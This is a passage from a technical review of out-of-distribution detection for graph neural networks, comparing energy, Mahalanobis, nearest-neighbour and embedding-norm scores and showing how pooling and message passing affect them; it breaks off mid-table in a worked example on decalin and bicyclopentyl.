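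A test by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how useful the common level is for detection on images. They divided the logits by a temperature T, which changes the energy to $-T \ln \sum_k e^{f_k/T}$. For large T this is approximately $-T \ln K$ minus the average logit, so at T = 1,000 the score ranks inputs almost entirely by the average logit. Detection got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000, so the average logit alone was a poorer detector than the full energy.

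This freedom can be useful if the training data include examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier to assign high energy to a large collection of other images. The average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, while classification error stayed at about 5%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, for an ideal classifier, this kind of training can set the energy without changing the optimal class probabilities. The rest of this section covers energies obtained without such examples.

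### Does training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

Wu and colleagues built GNNSafe, a detector that scores nodes by their energy and also averages energies over neighbours. They justify it with a proposition that gradient descent on the classification loss "will overall decrease the energy" of any in-distribution input. Their proof shows that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and they infer from this that the energy tends to fall. This inference needs another step, because lowering the other logits raises the energy.

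A short calculation fills the gap. The derivative of the energy with respect to $f_k$ is $-p_k$. If a gradient step of size η acts directly on the logits, the energy changes by approximately

$$\Delta E \approx \eta \Big( \sum_k p_k^2 - p_y \Big)$$

When the correct class is already the most probable one, $\sum_k p_k^2$ is at most $p_y$, so the energy falls or stays the same. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, a step of size 1 lowers the energy from −4.07 to −4.12. If the second class is correct, a step of the same size raises the energy to −3.38. So the proposition holds for inputs that the network classifies correctly, but can fail for others.

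A trained network usually classifies most of its training data correctly, so the tendency is probably real, but it only weakly supports the energy score. In the calculation, the average logit stays the same, and the energy falls only because the gap between the correct logit and the others grows. That also raises softmax confidence, so the proposition gives no reason to prefer energy over softmax confidence.

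The proposition also doesn't cover OOD inputs, and the detector works only if their energy is higher than that of ID inputs. All inputs pass through the same weights, so training can lower the energy of OOD inputs too, even more than it lowers the energy of ID inputs. In the earlier toy example, ethanol and dimethyl ether have energies of −3.31 and −3.13, while propane, the unfamiliar molecule, has an energy of −7.00. Like softmax confidence, energy ranks propane as the most familiar of the three.

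### Two classes, one ranking

For a two-class task, let m be the average of the two logits and Δ the gap between them. Then

$$E = -m - \ln\!\big(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\big), \qquad \max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\Delta|}}$$

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, depends only on the size of the gap and increases with it. If the two logits sum to the same constant for every input, m is also constant, and both scores depend only on |Δ|. A larger gap then means lower energy and higher confidence, so energy and softmax confidence rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. The two scores have identical AUROCs on ZINC, a collection of drug-like molecules, which is consistent with this result but doesn't prove that constant logit sums are the cause.

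With three or more classes, confidence and energy can rank inputs differently even when their logits have the same sum. For example, the logits (4, −2, −2) and (4.5, 2, −6.5) both sum to zero. The first set gives higher confidence (0.995 against 0.924), but the second gives lower energy (−4.58 against −4.00).

The sum of the logits need not be constant with two classes either. On Twitch, which has two classes, Wu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.336 for softmax confidence and 0.512 for energy. If both scores had come from one network, this would show that the logit sums varied. But the classification accuracies reported with the two scores differ (68.7% and 70.4%), so the scores probably came from different networks, which may explain some of the gap. Results on this dataset also vary a lot between experiments. For softmax confidence on users in the French region, Wu and colleagues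 report an AUROC of 0.218, and Chen and colleagues report 0.474.

A more avoidable problem arises when a two-class network outputs a single logit z, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of "active". The energy formula then needs a second logit, and there's more than one way to supply it. The pairs (0, z) and (−z/2, z/2) give the same probabilities but different energies:

| Single logit z | Probability of "active" | Energy of (0, z) | Energy of (−z/2, z/2) |
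|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −0.02 | −2.02 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −4.02 | −2.02 |

Under the first choice, the score flags molecules that the network confidently predicts to be inactive ahead of those with uncertain predictions. This would make it a bad detector of unfamiliar structures in a screening library where most molecules are inactive. The second choice reproduces the softmax ranking exactly, but the training data provide no reason to prefer either choice.

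*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) penalises variation in the sum of the logits during training to control their common level. If the penalty worked perfectly on a two-class task, energy would rank inputs exactly as softmax confidence does.

### Low energy far from the data

Energy also shares ReLU networks' overconfidence far from the training data. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) examine when the density $e^{-E(x)}/Z$ exists. The total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs must be finite, so the energy has to rise as inputs move away from the data. But if even one logit keeps growing in one of the network's unbounded linear regions, the energy falls without limit, and the most distant inputs look most like the training data.

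Fuchsgruber and colleagues show that if the directions in which the logits grow are random, the chance of a finite total is $(1/2)^{CL'}$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $L'$ is the number of unbounded regions. With two classes and five such regions, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Real weights aren't random, but the researchers expect the true chance to be even lower because training favors large logits for the correct class.

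The remedy, GEBM, works on a network that has already been trained. It fits a Gaussian to the outputs for each class's training nodes and adds to the energy a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between an input's output and the class mean. The logits grow only linearly with this distance, so the penalty outweighs them far from the data. GEBM computes the logits from the node features alone, then accounts for the graph by combining three energies, two of them smoothed over neighbours in different ways.

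| Dataset | Noise features: classifier energy | Noise features: GEBM | Withheld classes: classifier energy | Withheld classes: GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML (citations) | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.899 | 0.916 |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 0.426 | 0.924 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Coauthor-CS (authors) | 0.288 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.928 |

The noise test replaces the features of some nodes with random numbers unlike any in the training data. The AUROC of classifier energy falls below 0.5 on all three datasets, as the theory predicts for distant inputs. When the unfamiliar nodes instead come from withheld classes, classifier energy does fairly well and GEBM improves on it by less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian penalty, because GEBM changes several things at once. GEBM needs no retraining or sampling, so trying it takes little compute, but Fuchsgruber and colleagues designed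 and tested it only for homophilic graphs.

### Fitting an energy to the training data

Another approach is to train the energy directly. Grathwohl and colleagues did this for images with JEM, which trains the model to classify the training images and also to give them high density. The normalising constant Z is impossible to compute for images, so JEM draws sample images from the model's current density and raises their energy, while lowering the energy of real images. This trains the common level of the logits.

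An energy with a proper training signal isn't automatically a better OOD score. When JEM was trained on CIFAR-10, its density separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 0.67. The energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91 in experiments by Liu and colleagues, and it also did better on the two other image sets they compared. JEM also took about 36 hours to train on one graphics processor, and Grathwohl and colleagues accepted less stable training in return for faster sampling.

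On graphs, sampling is harder still, because a node's input includes its neighbours, and edges are discrete. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their method, DeGEM, by sampling embeddings. An encoder first turns each node and its surroundings into an embedding h. A small second network, the energy head, then maps h to a single number g(h), which defines a density over embeddings. The loss for the head is

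$$L_{\text{energy}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(h_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g(\tilde h_j)$$

The $h_i$ are embeddings of real nodes, and the $\tilde h_j$ are samples from the head's current density. The method produces each sample by moving a starting vector 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding random noise at each step. Minimising the loss lowers the energy of real embeddings and raises that of the samples, until the two groups have the same distribution.

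Adding the same constant to g for every embedding changes neither this loss nor the ranking. The loss does change if the amount added varies between embeddings, so the head learns the part of the score that cross-entropy leaves free. Training the head also requires no class labels. DeGEM's average AUROC on four datasets was 0.967 with 10% of the training labels and 0.969 with all of them.

The reported gains are large. DeGEM averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on the four homophilic datasets and 0.98 on the three heterophilic ones, while the best of the other methods trained without OOD examples reached 0.89 and 0.77. Chen and colleagues also added and removed parts of the method on two datasets of each kind:

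| Source of the energy | Training of the encoder | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class logits | Classification | 0.769 |
| Class logits | Classification and contrastive | 0.739 |
| Fitted energy head | Classification | 0.722 |
| Fitted energy head | Classification and contrastive | 0.878 |
| Fitted energy head | The same, with a five-hop encoder | 0.956 |
| Full DeGEM | The same, with two further refinements | 0.969 |

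The contrastive training teaches the encoder to distinguish real nodes from nodes in a copy of the graph with shuffled features. Fitting an energy to embeddings from ordinary classification training gave worse detection than using the class logits. This makes sense if those embeddings have lost the information that marks a node as unfamiliar, since no density over them can recover it. The energy head helped only when combined with contrastive training.

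The five-hop encoder, which draws on nodes up to five edges away, accounts for another large part of the gain. The comparison doesn't test this encoder with ordinary class logits, so it's unclear how much of DeGEM's advantage comes from the fitted energy and how much from a better encoder. The encoder does improve classification, raising average accuracy on the heterophilic datasets from 38% with the standard network to 53%.

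Some of the tests may also favour the method. One creates OOD nodes by keeping the features and replacing the edges with random ones, while the contrastive training keeps the edges and shuffles the features. Both break the link between a node's features and its neighbours, so the encoder was trained on something similar to the test. On Cora, DeGEM improved on classifier energy by 0.20 in this test, but by only 0.04 when the OOD nodes came from withheld classes. Chen and colleagues themselves say that results on some datasets are close to the maximum and that the field needs harder benchmarks.

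DeGEM's main computational burden is the sampling during training. Scoring a new node takes only one pass through the encoder and the head. But unlike classifier energy or GEBM, DeGEM can't simply be added to an already trained network. All seven of its test datasets are for node classification, so these results don't show how well a fitted energy would work on the pooled embeddings of whole molecules.

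## Mahalanobis distance between graph embeddings

The Mahalanobis score is computed from the graph's embedding instead of its logits. In the toy example, propane looked familiar by both confidence and energy, even though its embedding lay outside the range of the two training molecules, which a distance between embeddings can take into account. The score also works for regression networks, which have no class logits, if the detector treats all the training graphs as one class.

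Lee and colleagues proposed the score for image classifiers in 2018 and applied it to several layers of the network. Researchers have since moved to the last layer before the logits, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). The procedure has five steps.

1. Run every training graph through the trained network and record its embedding h.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
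3. Subtract from each embedding its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together.
4. Invert Σ.
5. Score a test graph by its smallest distance to any class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) = \min_c \sum_j \frac{\big(u_j^\top(h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

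This is the squared distance, which gives the same ranking as the distance. On the right, the $u_j$ are the directions in which the training embeddings vary independently, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in each. A deviation increases the distance more in a direction where the training embeddings vary little.

If a class has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), its standard deviations along the two axes are 2 and 0.5. The embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1 and (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16, because they are one and four standard deviations away. If a second class with the same covariance had its mean at (0, 3), the score of (0, 2) would drop to 1/0.25 = 4, because the score uses the nearest class.

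### One bell-shaped cluster per class

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cluster. Suppose a class has two equal-sized clusters, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The class mean is then (0, 0), where there may be no training graphs, and an unfamiliar graph embedded there gets a score of zero.

A graph class may well not form a single cluster. "Inactive" molecules, for example, have little in common except that they failed a test. Some graph detectors ignore the class labels altogether. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* describes a version that groups the embeddings with k-means clustering, typically using only one cluster for the whole training set. An unfamiliar class that lies between the known ones, as five-triangle graphs seem to in the triangle-counting data, could then be close to the overall mean.

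Müller and Hein tested the Gaussian assumption on image models. In high dimensions, the lengths of Gaussian embeddings should vary little within a class, but they varied far more in SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier. On NINCO, a set of images from unknown classes, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with this model and 31.3% with a slightly less accurate model whose embeddings were close to Gaussian.

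### The same spread for every class

A single shared covariance also assumes that all classes spread out equally. If two equally common classes of one-dimensional embeddings have standard deviations of 1 and 3, their shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

| Graph | Distance from nearest mean | Score with shared variance | Score with the class's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, near the tight class | 4 | 3.2 | 16 |
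| ID, in the loose class | 6 | 7.2 | 4 |

The shared variance reverses the ranking. Estimating a separate covariance for each class would fix this, but each estimate would use far fewer graphs. ENZYMES, for example, has only about 100 graphs per class.

Müller and Hein divide every embedding by its length before computing the means and covariance. Classes with longer embeddings often spread out more, and this step removes much of the difference. On SwinV2-B, the measured deviation of class variances from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved. Two of those three came from a training recipe that already produces well-behaved embedding lengths.

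These results all come from images, but there are hints that the remedy might suit graphs too. *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that GNN embeddings of the same class tend to point in the same direction, and that unfamiliar nodes with long embeddings cause systematic errors in energy scores. Ding, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *SGOOD*, had already built normalisation into a detector for whole graphs. Under sum pooling, however, an embedding's length also reflects the graph's size, so normalising removes some information that a detector might need.

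### Too few graphs for the covariance

A covariance matrix for d-dimensional embeddings has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. MiniMol's embeddings have 512 dimensions, which gives 131,328 entries to estimate, and many graph datasets have only a few hundred graphs. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) points out that a covariance matrix estimated from n examples has rank at most n − 1. If n − 1 is less than d, the training embeddings don't vary in some directions, and the matrix lacks the inverse that Mahalanobis distance uses. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions, so a graph that differs from a class mean only in those directions has a distance of zero from it.

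Having slightly more graphs than dimensions isn't enough either. If N training embeddings of dimension d come from a single Gaussian, a new in-distribution graph scores on average about N/(N − d − 2) times as high as a training graph. With 600 graphs, this factor is about 2 for 300 dimensions and 6 for 500. A threshold set on the training graphs would then reject nearly every new graph, whether or not it is in-distribution. Setting the threshold on held-out graphs solves that problem, but the ranking is still noisy.

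Talur and colleagues isolated the effect of the covariance estimate in a text classifier with 768-dimensional embeddings, trained on five examples per class (60 in total). AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 0.989 when they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

In practice those extra examples don't exist, so the alternative is to regularise the covariance. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

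$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here tr(Σ)/d is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0.1, diag(4, 0.25) becomes diag(3.81, 0.44), and the scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 16 to 1.05 and 9.14. With α = 1, both scores would be 1.88, because the score is then the ordinary squared distance divided by the average variance. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α to minimise the expected error of the estimated matrix.

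| Text data | Examples | AUROC, plain covariance | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| 12 classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| 150 classes | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| 150 classes | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance did almost as well on the two smallest sets. Both remedies take almost no extra computation, so one of them is probably worth using with 600 graphs and 512 dimensions. The problem mostly goes away with small embeddings. *Disentangled Graph Prompting*, for example, uses networks with 32 output dimensions, so the covariance has only 528 distinct entries.

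A weaker fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 after scaling embeddings to unit length. This makes the matrix invertible, but a direction with no training variance still gets a weight of 100,000. In 512 dimensions, unit-length embeddings have an average variance of at most about 0.002 per dimension, which corresponds to a weight of about 500. Chance deviations in directions with no training variance can therefore dominate the score.

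Shrinkage helps little when unfamiliar graphs differ from familiar ones in a direction where the familiar ones already vary a lot. The embedding (2, 0) is such a case, and its score barely moved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines this limit in text models. It also reports an AUROC of 0.326 when the examples used to fit the detector included a class that counted as OOD in the test. Removing that class from the training set raised the AUROC to 0.911. Even without such a mistake, a few training outliers that lie towards the OOD inputs can stretch the covariance in that direction and make those inputs look closer, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows for images.

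### Nearest neighbours and local outliers

A nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from a test embedding to its k nearest training embeddings, although some versions use only the distance to the k-th. It needs no class means or covariance, and the training data can have any shape, including two clusters with a gap between them. But the score still depends on Euclidean distance being meaningful, and embedding dimensions with a larger numerical range contribute more to that distance. A given distance also counts as equally suspicious whether the training embeddings in that region are dense or sparse.

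The local outlier factor (LOF) drops that last assumption. It compares the density of training points around the test embedding with the density around its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of the k training points nearest to x, and the local density ρ is one over a point's average distance to its own neighbours, with some smoothing. If training graphs are 0.1 apart in one region and 1 apart in another, an unfamiliar graph 0.5 away from the dense region has a LOF of about 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a familiar graph in the sparse region has a LOF of about 1. The nearest-neighbour score would wrongly rank the familiar graph as more unusual, with a score of 1 against 0.5 for the unfamiliar graph.

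If a bad assumption about shape were the main problem on graphs, the more flexible scores should do much better. The materials benchmark by Yu and colleagues allows a rough check, because it applied them all to the same embeddings:

| Detector | What it drops | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian, large activations capped | – | 0.512 |
| Mahalanobis, up to 128 Gaussians | A single cluster | 0.513 |
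| Kernel density estimate | Gaussian clusters | 0.518 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 20), unit-length embeddings | Gaussian clusters, covariance, length | 0.512 |
| Local outlier factor | Gaussian clusters, covariance, equal density | 0.526 |
| Cosine similarity to the closest training graph | Gaussian clusters, covariance, length | 0.531 |

The most flexible scores gain at most 0.02 over a single Gaussian. On Müller and Hein's image models, the plain Mahalanobis score beat nearest neighbours, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% against 48.9%, so estimating a covariance can help when there is enough data.

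In 153 of the 264 materials combinations, the property predictor made larger errors on OOD materials than on ID ones. Within this group, each doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error went with an AUROC about 0.18 higher for cosine similarity and 0.09 higher for the Mahalanobis mixture. Distance scores therefore did better where a warning would have been more useful, a pattern not visible in the averages. Computing the ratio requires labels for the OOD materials, so users can't rely on it to decide in advance whether to trust the detector.

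### Embedding length as a signal

Normalising embeddings discards their length, which can itself serve as a score. However, unfamiliar inputs don't reliably have shorter or longer embeddings. Earlier work on images found that they had shorter ones, but Müller and Hein show that this does not hold in general. Yu and colleagues scored inputs with longer embeddings as more unfamiliar, the opposite of an earlier image method, and got a mean AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level.

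Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) argue in *Refining Norms* that the raw length of a graph embedding is useful only when compared with a local reference. Typical lengths differ between classes and between roles in a network, so a length that is normal for one node may be unusual for another. Their method, RAGNOR, keeps the trained GNN and refines its embedding lengths in three stages. It first converts each length to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the overall average. It then compares each node with the median of its neighbourhood. Finally, it adds information from several hops away, which helps nodes with few neighbours.

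Using the median of the neighbours' z-scores limits the influence of a few unfamiliar neighbours. Suppose a node has a z-score of 3 and its three neighbours have 0.1, 0.3 and 2.9. The node's score is 1.9 above the neighbours' mean of 1.1, but 2.7 above their median of 0.3. The median doesn't help when most of the neighbourhood is unfamiliar, because it is then high too, and only the overall z-score or more distant nodes can reveal the problem.

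Gu and colleagues report that RAGNOR's detection is competitive with or better than that of alternative methods on several node-level and graph-level benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the result on materials, because that test used raw length with no reference. But the results don't show how much of RAGNOR's performance comes from length and how much from comparing neighbours, a step that could also improve other scores.

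### What the encoder keeps

Every score in this section also depends on the encoder giving unfamiliar graphs different embeddings from familiar ones. The encoder may not do this, as in the earlier image example, where dogs had almost the same embeddings as cats.

Yu and colleagues tested the assumption that embeddings carry information about whether an input is OOD. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on embeddings labelled ID or OOD. The probe needs OOD examples for training, so it isn't a usable detector, but it gives a rough idea of how much of this information the embeddings contain. For networks that predict refractive index or shear stiffness, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.60, and on some shifts it came close to 1. The best detector averaged 0.57 and 0.56 on the two tasks. For bulk stiffness, formation energy and vibration frequency, the probe did no better than chance,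 and replacing it with a small neural network didn't help.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the first two tasks need better detectors and the other three need better encoders. The case for better detectors is fairly weak, because the gap between the probe and the best detector is only 0.03 to 0.04. Part of that gap is probably unavoidable, since the probe learned from OOD labels which direction to use.

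The shear and bulk datasets each contain 10,987 crystals, and the benchmark applied the same 15 kinds of shift to both, but only the shear networks kept a detectable trace of the shifts. The suggested explanation is that a network can predict bulk stiffness from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, and discards other information. Even so, it is surprising that a probe can't distinguish oxides from other materials, because the network receives the elements as input. The embeddings are public, so an independent check would be easy.

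### Changing the embedding and keeping the distance

*Disentangled Graph Prompting* introduces DGP, a method that changes the input to a GNN encoder while keeping the encoder's weights fixed. The encoder has already been trained contrastively on unlabelled graphs. For each existing edge, a small network takes the embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs a new edge weight, which controls how strongly the nodes influence each other during message passing. DGP does not add or remove edges.

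DGP trains two of these small networks. One learns weights that make the graph's class easy to predict, which emphasises the patterns that distinguish the known classes. The other learns weights that make the predicted class probabilities equal, which favours patterns common to all the training graphs. The frozen encoder embeds both reweighted graphs, and the detector combines their Mahalanobis-based scores.

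The evaluation used ten pairs of datasets, mostly molecules, with one dataset of each pair as ID and the other as OOD. The averages over the ten pairs are:

| Pre-training method | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Frozen encoder with DGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| SimGRACE | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.865 |

The Mahalanobis formula stays the same throughout, so the gains of 0.12 and 0.14 over the frozen encoder come from changes to the embeddings. The fine-tuned encoders were trained with the same losses as DGP but updated all their weights, and they improved much less, plausibly because fine-tuning on a small dataset erases some of what the encoder learned in pre-training. Pre-training did matter for DGP, since its AUROCs on three of the pairs were about 11% lower on average with a randomly initialised encoder than with one pre-trained using GCL.

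In the materials benchmark, changing the score while keeping the embeddings moved the mean AUROC by less than 0.04. The two sets of results suggest that on graphs the embedding usually limits detection more than the score does, whereas in the image and text experiments, correcting the distance alone brought large gains. But the graph studies used different data, and neither varied both the embedding and the score on the same graphs. Applying a nearest-neighbour score to DGP's embeddings, for example, would show whether they are better in general or only better suited to Mahalanobis distance. The second is possible because one of DGP's loss terms, as written, rewards small Mahalanobis distances for training graphs.

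DGP's gains may also be smaller in practice. It has several settings to tune on validation sets that contained OOD graphs from the same source as the test sets, whereas a frozen encoder has almost none. Some test sets are also small. ENZYMES has about 60 ID test graphs, so an AUROC from a single split has a standard error of roughly 0.045, and DGP's gain over the frozen GCL encoder there was 0.063. On Tox21, a larger set of molecules, the gain was 0.179. On AIDS, the frozen encoder already reached an AUROC of 0.975, and DGP made no difference.

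## How pooling and message passing distort or hide the signal

Every score discussed so far depends on vectors that message passing produces and, for whole graphs, on pooling. Pooling can make a score rise or fall with the number of nodes in a graph, even when the nodes are ordinary. Either step can also erase a difference between two inputs, and no score computed from its output can detect that difference.

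### Sum pooling makes confidence depend on size

If a graph has logits of 4, 1 and 0, adding an unconnected copy of it to the input doubles them to 8, 2 and 0 under sum pooling, provided the output layer is linear and has no bias term. No edge joins the copies, so message passing gives each node the same vector as before. Sum pooling then adds up twice as many vectors, which doubles the embedding and therefore the logits. Likewise, a graph with half as many of each node vector would have half the logits.

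| Size | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.736 | −2.31 |
| Original | (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.07 |
| Double | (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 | −8.00 |

Both scores rank the doubled graph as the most familiar, although only its size has changed. If the training graphs were the original size, a detector using either score would tend to flag smaller graphs and accept larger ones. This bias would help in the HIV split described earlier, where the unfamiliar molecules are the small ones, but it would push the AUROC below 0.5 if the detector were trained on small molecules and tested on large ones.

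Confidence rises with size whenever one class has the top logit, but energy can move either way. Doubling the logits −6, −9 and −10 raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997, while the energy rises from 5.93 to 12.00. In general, multiplying the logits by α changes the energy at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{d\alpha} = -\sum_k p_k f_k$$

where the $p_k$ are the class probabilities at the current α. The energy falls as long as the probability-weighted average of the logits is positive. This is always true if the logits sum to zero and aren't all equal, because the larger logits get more weight. Weight decay tends to push a network without bias terms towards zero sums, so falling energy is probably the more common case.

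Real networks usually have bias terms, which matter less as the graph gets larger because they don't grow with it. Real molecules are also connected, and joining the two copies with a bond would change only the vectors of atoms within L bonds of the join, where L is the number of message-passing rounds.

### Mean pooling makes large graphs look typical

Under mean pooling, a graph made of two separate copies of another graph has the same embedding as the original, so its confidence and energy don't change. Size still affects the Mahalanobis distance, because an average over many nodes varies less than an average over a few.

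Suppose the node vectors are independent draws from one distribution with d dimensions and covariance C. The mean of n such vectors has covariance C/n. If every training graph has N nodes, the detector measures distance in units of the training covariance, C/N. The expected squared distance of a test graph with n nodes is then

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \text{tr}\Big[\big(C/N\big)^{-1}\, C/n\Big] = \frac{dN}{n}$$

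The table gives the values for two dimensions and training graphs of 40 nodes, along with the AUROC against new graphs of 40 nodes. In two dimensions, the AUROC equals N/(N + n) if the pooled vectors are Gaussian.

| Nodes in the test graph | Expected squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The detector flags small graphs but scores large ones as more in-distribution than the training graphs. With 20 dimensions, the AUROC for 160-node graphs falls below 0.01.

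Real data break several of these assumptions. Message passing makes neighbouring vectors similar, so they aren't independent, although the variance of the mean still shrinks with graph size if the similarity is confined to nearby nodes. Training graphs also vary in size. Large graphs may contain a different mix of nodes, and if this shifts the average node vector by δ, the expected score rises by $N\,\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta$. For the 160-node graphs, a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations brings the expected score back up to 2, so a modest real difference can outweigh the size effect.

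Sum pooling changes the picture. If the node vectors have mean m, the expected squared distance becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{dn}{N} + \frac{(n-N)^2}{N}\, m^\top C^{-1} m$$

With $m^\top C^{-1} m = 1$, the expected squared distance is 23 for the 10-node graphs and 368 for the 160-node graphs, against 2 for graphs of the training size, so the distance now flags both. A training set with a wide range of sizes would weaken this effect, because the covariance would include the variation in size. The effect is some reason to prefer sum pooling with a distance score for catching unusual sizes, although counting the nodes would be easier.

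### A small unusual part in a large graph

*Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about averaging. It applies to networks that take a mean or weighted mean over neighbours and finish with mean pooling, including many attention-based models. If the graphs come from one of several standard random models and have independent, bounded node features, the network's output converges to a constant as the graphs grow. Convergence was rapid in experiments, including on a real dataset split by graph size. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for some networks with mean or maximum pooling.

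These theorems concern graphs from a single random model. Graphs from a different model may converge to a different constant, in which case large graphs would be the easiest to separate, so the theorems don't imply that large unfamiliar graphs are undetectable. But the effect of an anomaly confined to one part of a graph does shrink as the graph grows.

Suppose six atoms in a molecule have vectors two standard deviations away from normal in the same direction. With sum pooling, they shift the molecule's embedding by 12 single-atom standard deviations, while chance variation among n independent atoms is about √n in the same units. The shift is therefore about three times the chance variation in a molecule of 16 atoms, but only about equal to it in a molecule of 144. Mean pooling divides both by n, so the ratio stays the same. Max pooling can preserve the signal, but only if the unusual atoms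 have the largest value in some position of the vector.

### Confidence on much larger graphs

In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable a GNN's confidence is on graphs larger than those it was trained on. They trained three types of GNN on the smallest half of the graphs in each dataset and tested them on the largest tenth. Average graph size rose from 20 atoms in training to 61 in testing for NCI1, a set of molecules, and from 15 nodes to 138 for PROTEINS. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

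The paper's training method, G-ΔUQ, subtracts a randomly chosen reference vector, called an anchor, from a representation inside the network, then passes both the difference and the anchor to the remaining layers. At test time the model repeats this with several anchors, averages the predictions, and lowers its confidence where they disagree. For every dataset and type of network, some version of this method had the best accuracy and the best calibration. An earlier version of the paper, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), also included D&D, a protein dataset where the average graph size rises from 144 nodes to 746, and anchoring after pooling helped most there.

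Class frequencies also change with graph size in these tests. One class makes up 62% of the small NCI1 graphs but 19% of the large ones. In PROTEINS, the share of one class rises from 42% of the small graphs to 90% of the large ones. A network that has learned the wrong class frequencies can be overconfident on large graphs even if size has no effect on its logits.

Poor calibration also doesn't tell us whether confidence ranks unfamiliar graphs correctly. Trivedi and colleagues measured this ranking in eight tests on data from the *GOOD* benchmark, some of which changed the size of the graphs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.755 under covariate shift in the size of synthetic graphs, but 0.345 under covariate shift in the length of sentences represented as graphs. Both shifts change the number of nodes, but in the second the ranking was reversed, with unfamiliar graphs usually receiving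 higher confidence than familiar ones. The calculations above show how a reversal could arise, but this experiment didn't compare types of pooling, so it doesn't identify the cause.

### Two molecules with one embedding

Message passing can lose differences between graphs before the pooling step. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses decalin and bicyclopentyl as an example of real molecules that ordinary message passing can't distinguish. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, but decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond.

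To see why, we sort the carbons into three types by position. We then give every carbon a starting value of 1 and apply the update rule from the ethanol example, in which each atom adds its neighbours' values to its own.

| Type of carbon | Number in each molecule | Neighbours | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bonded to three carbons | 2 | A, B, B | 4 | 14 |
| B: next to an A | 4 | A, C | 3 | 10 |
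| C: the others | 4 | B, C | 3 | 9 |

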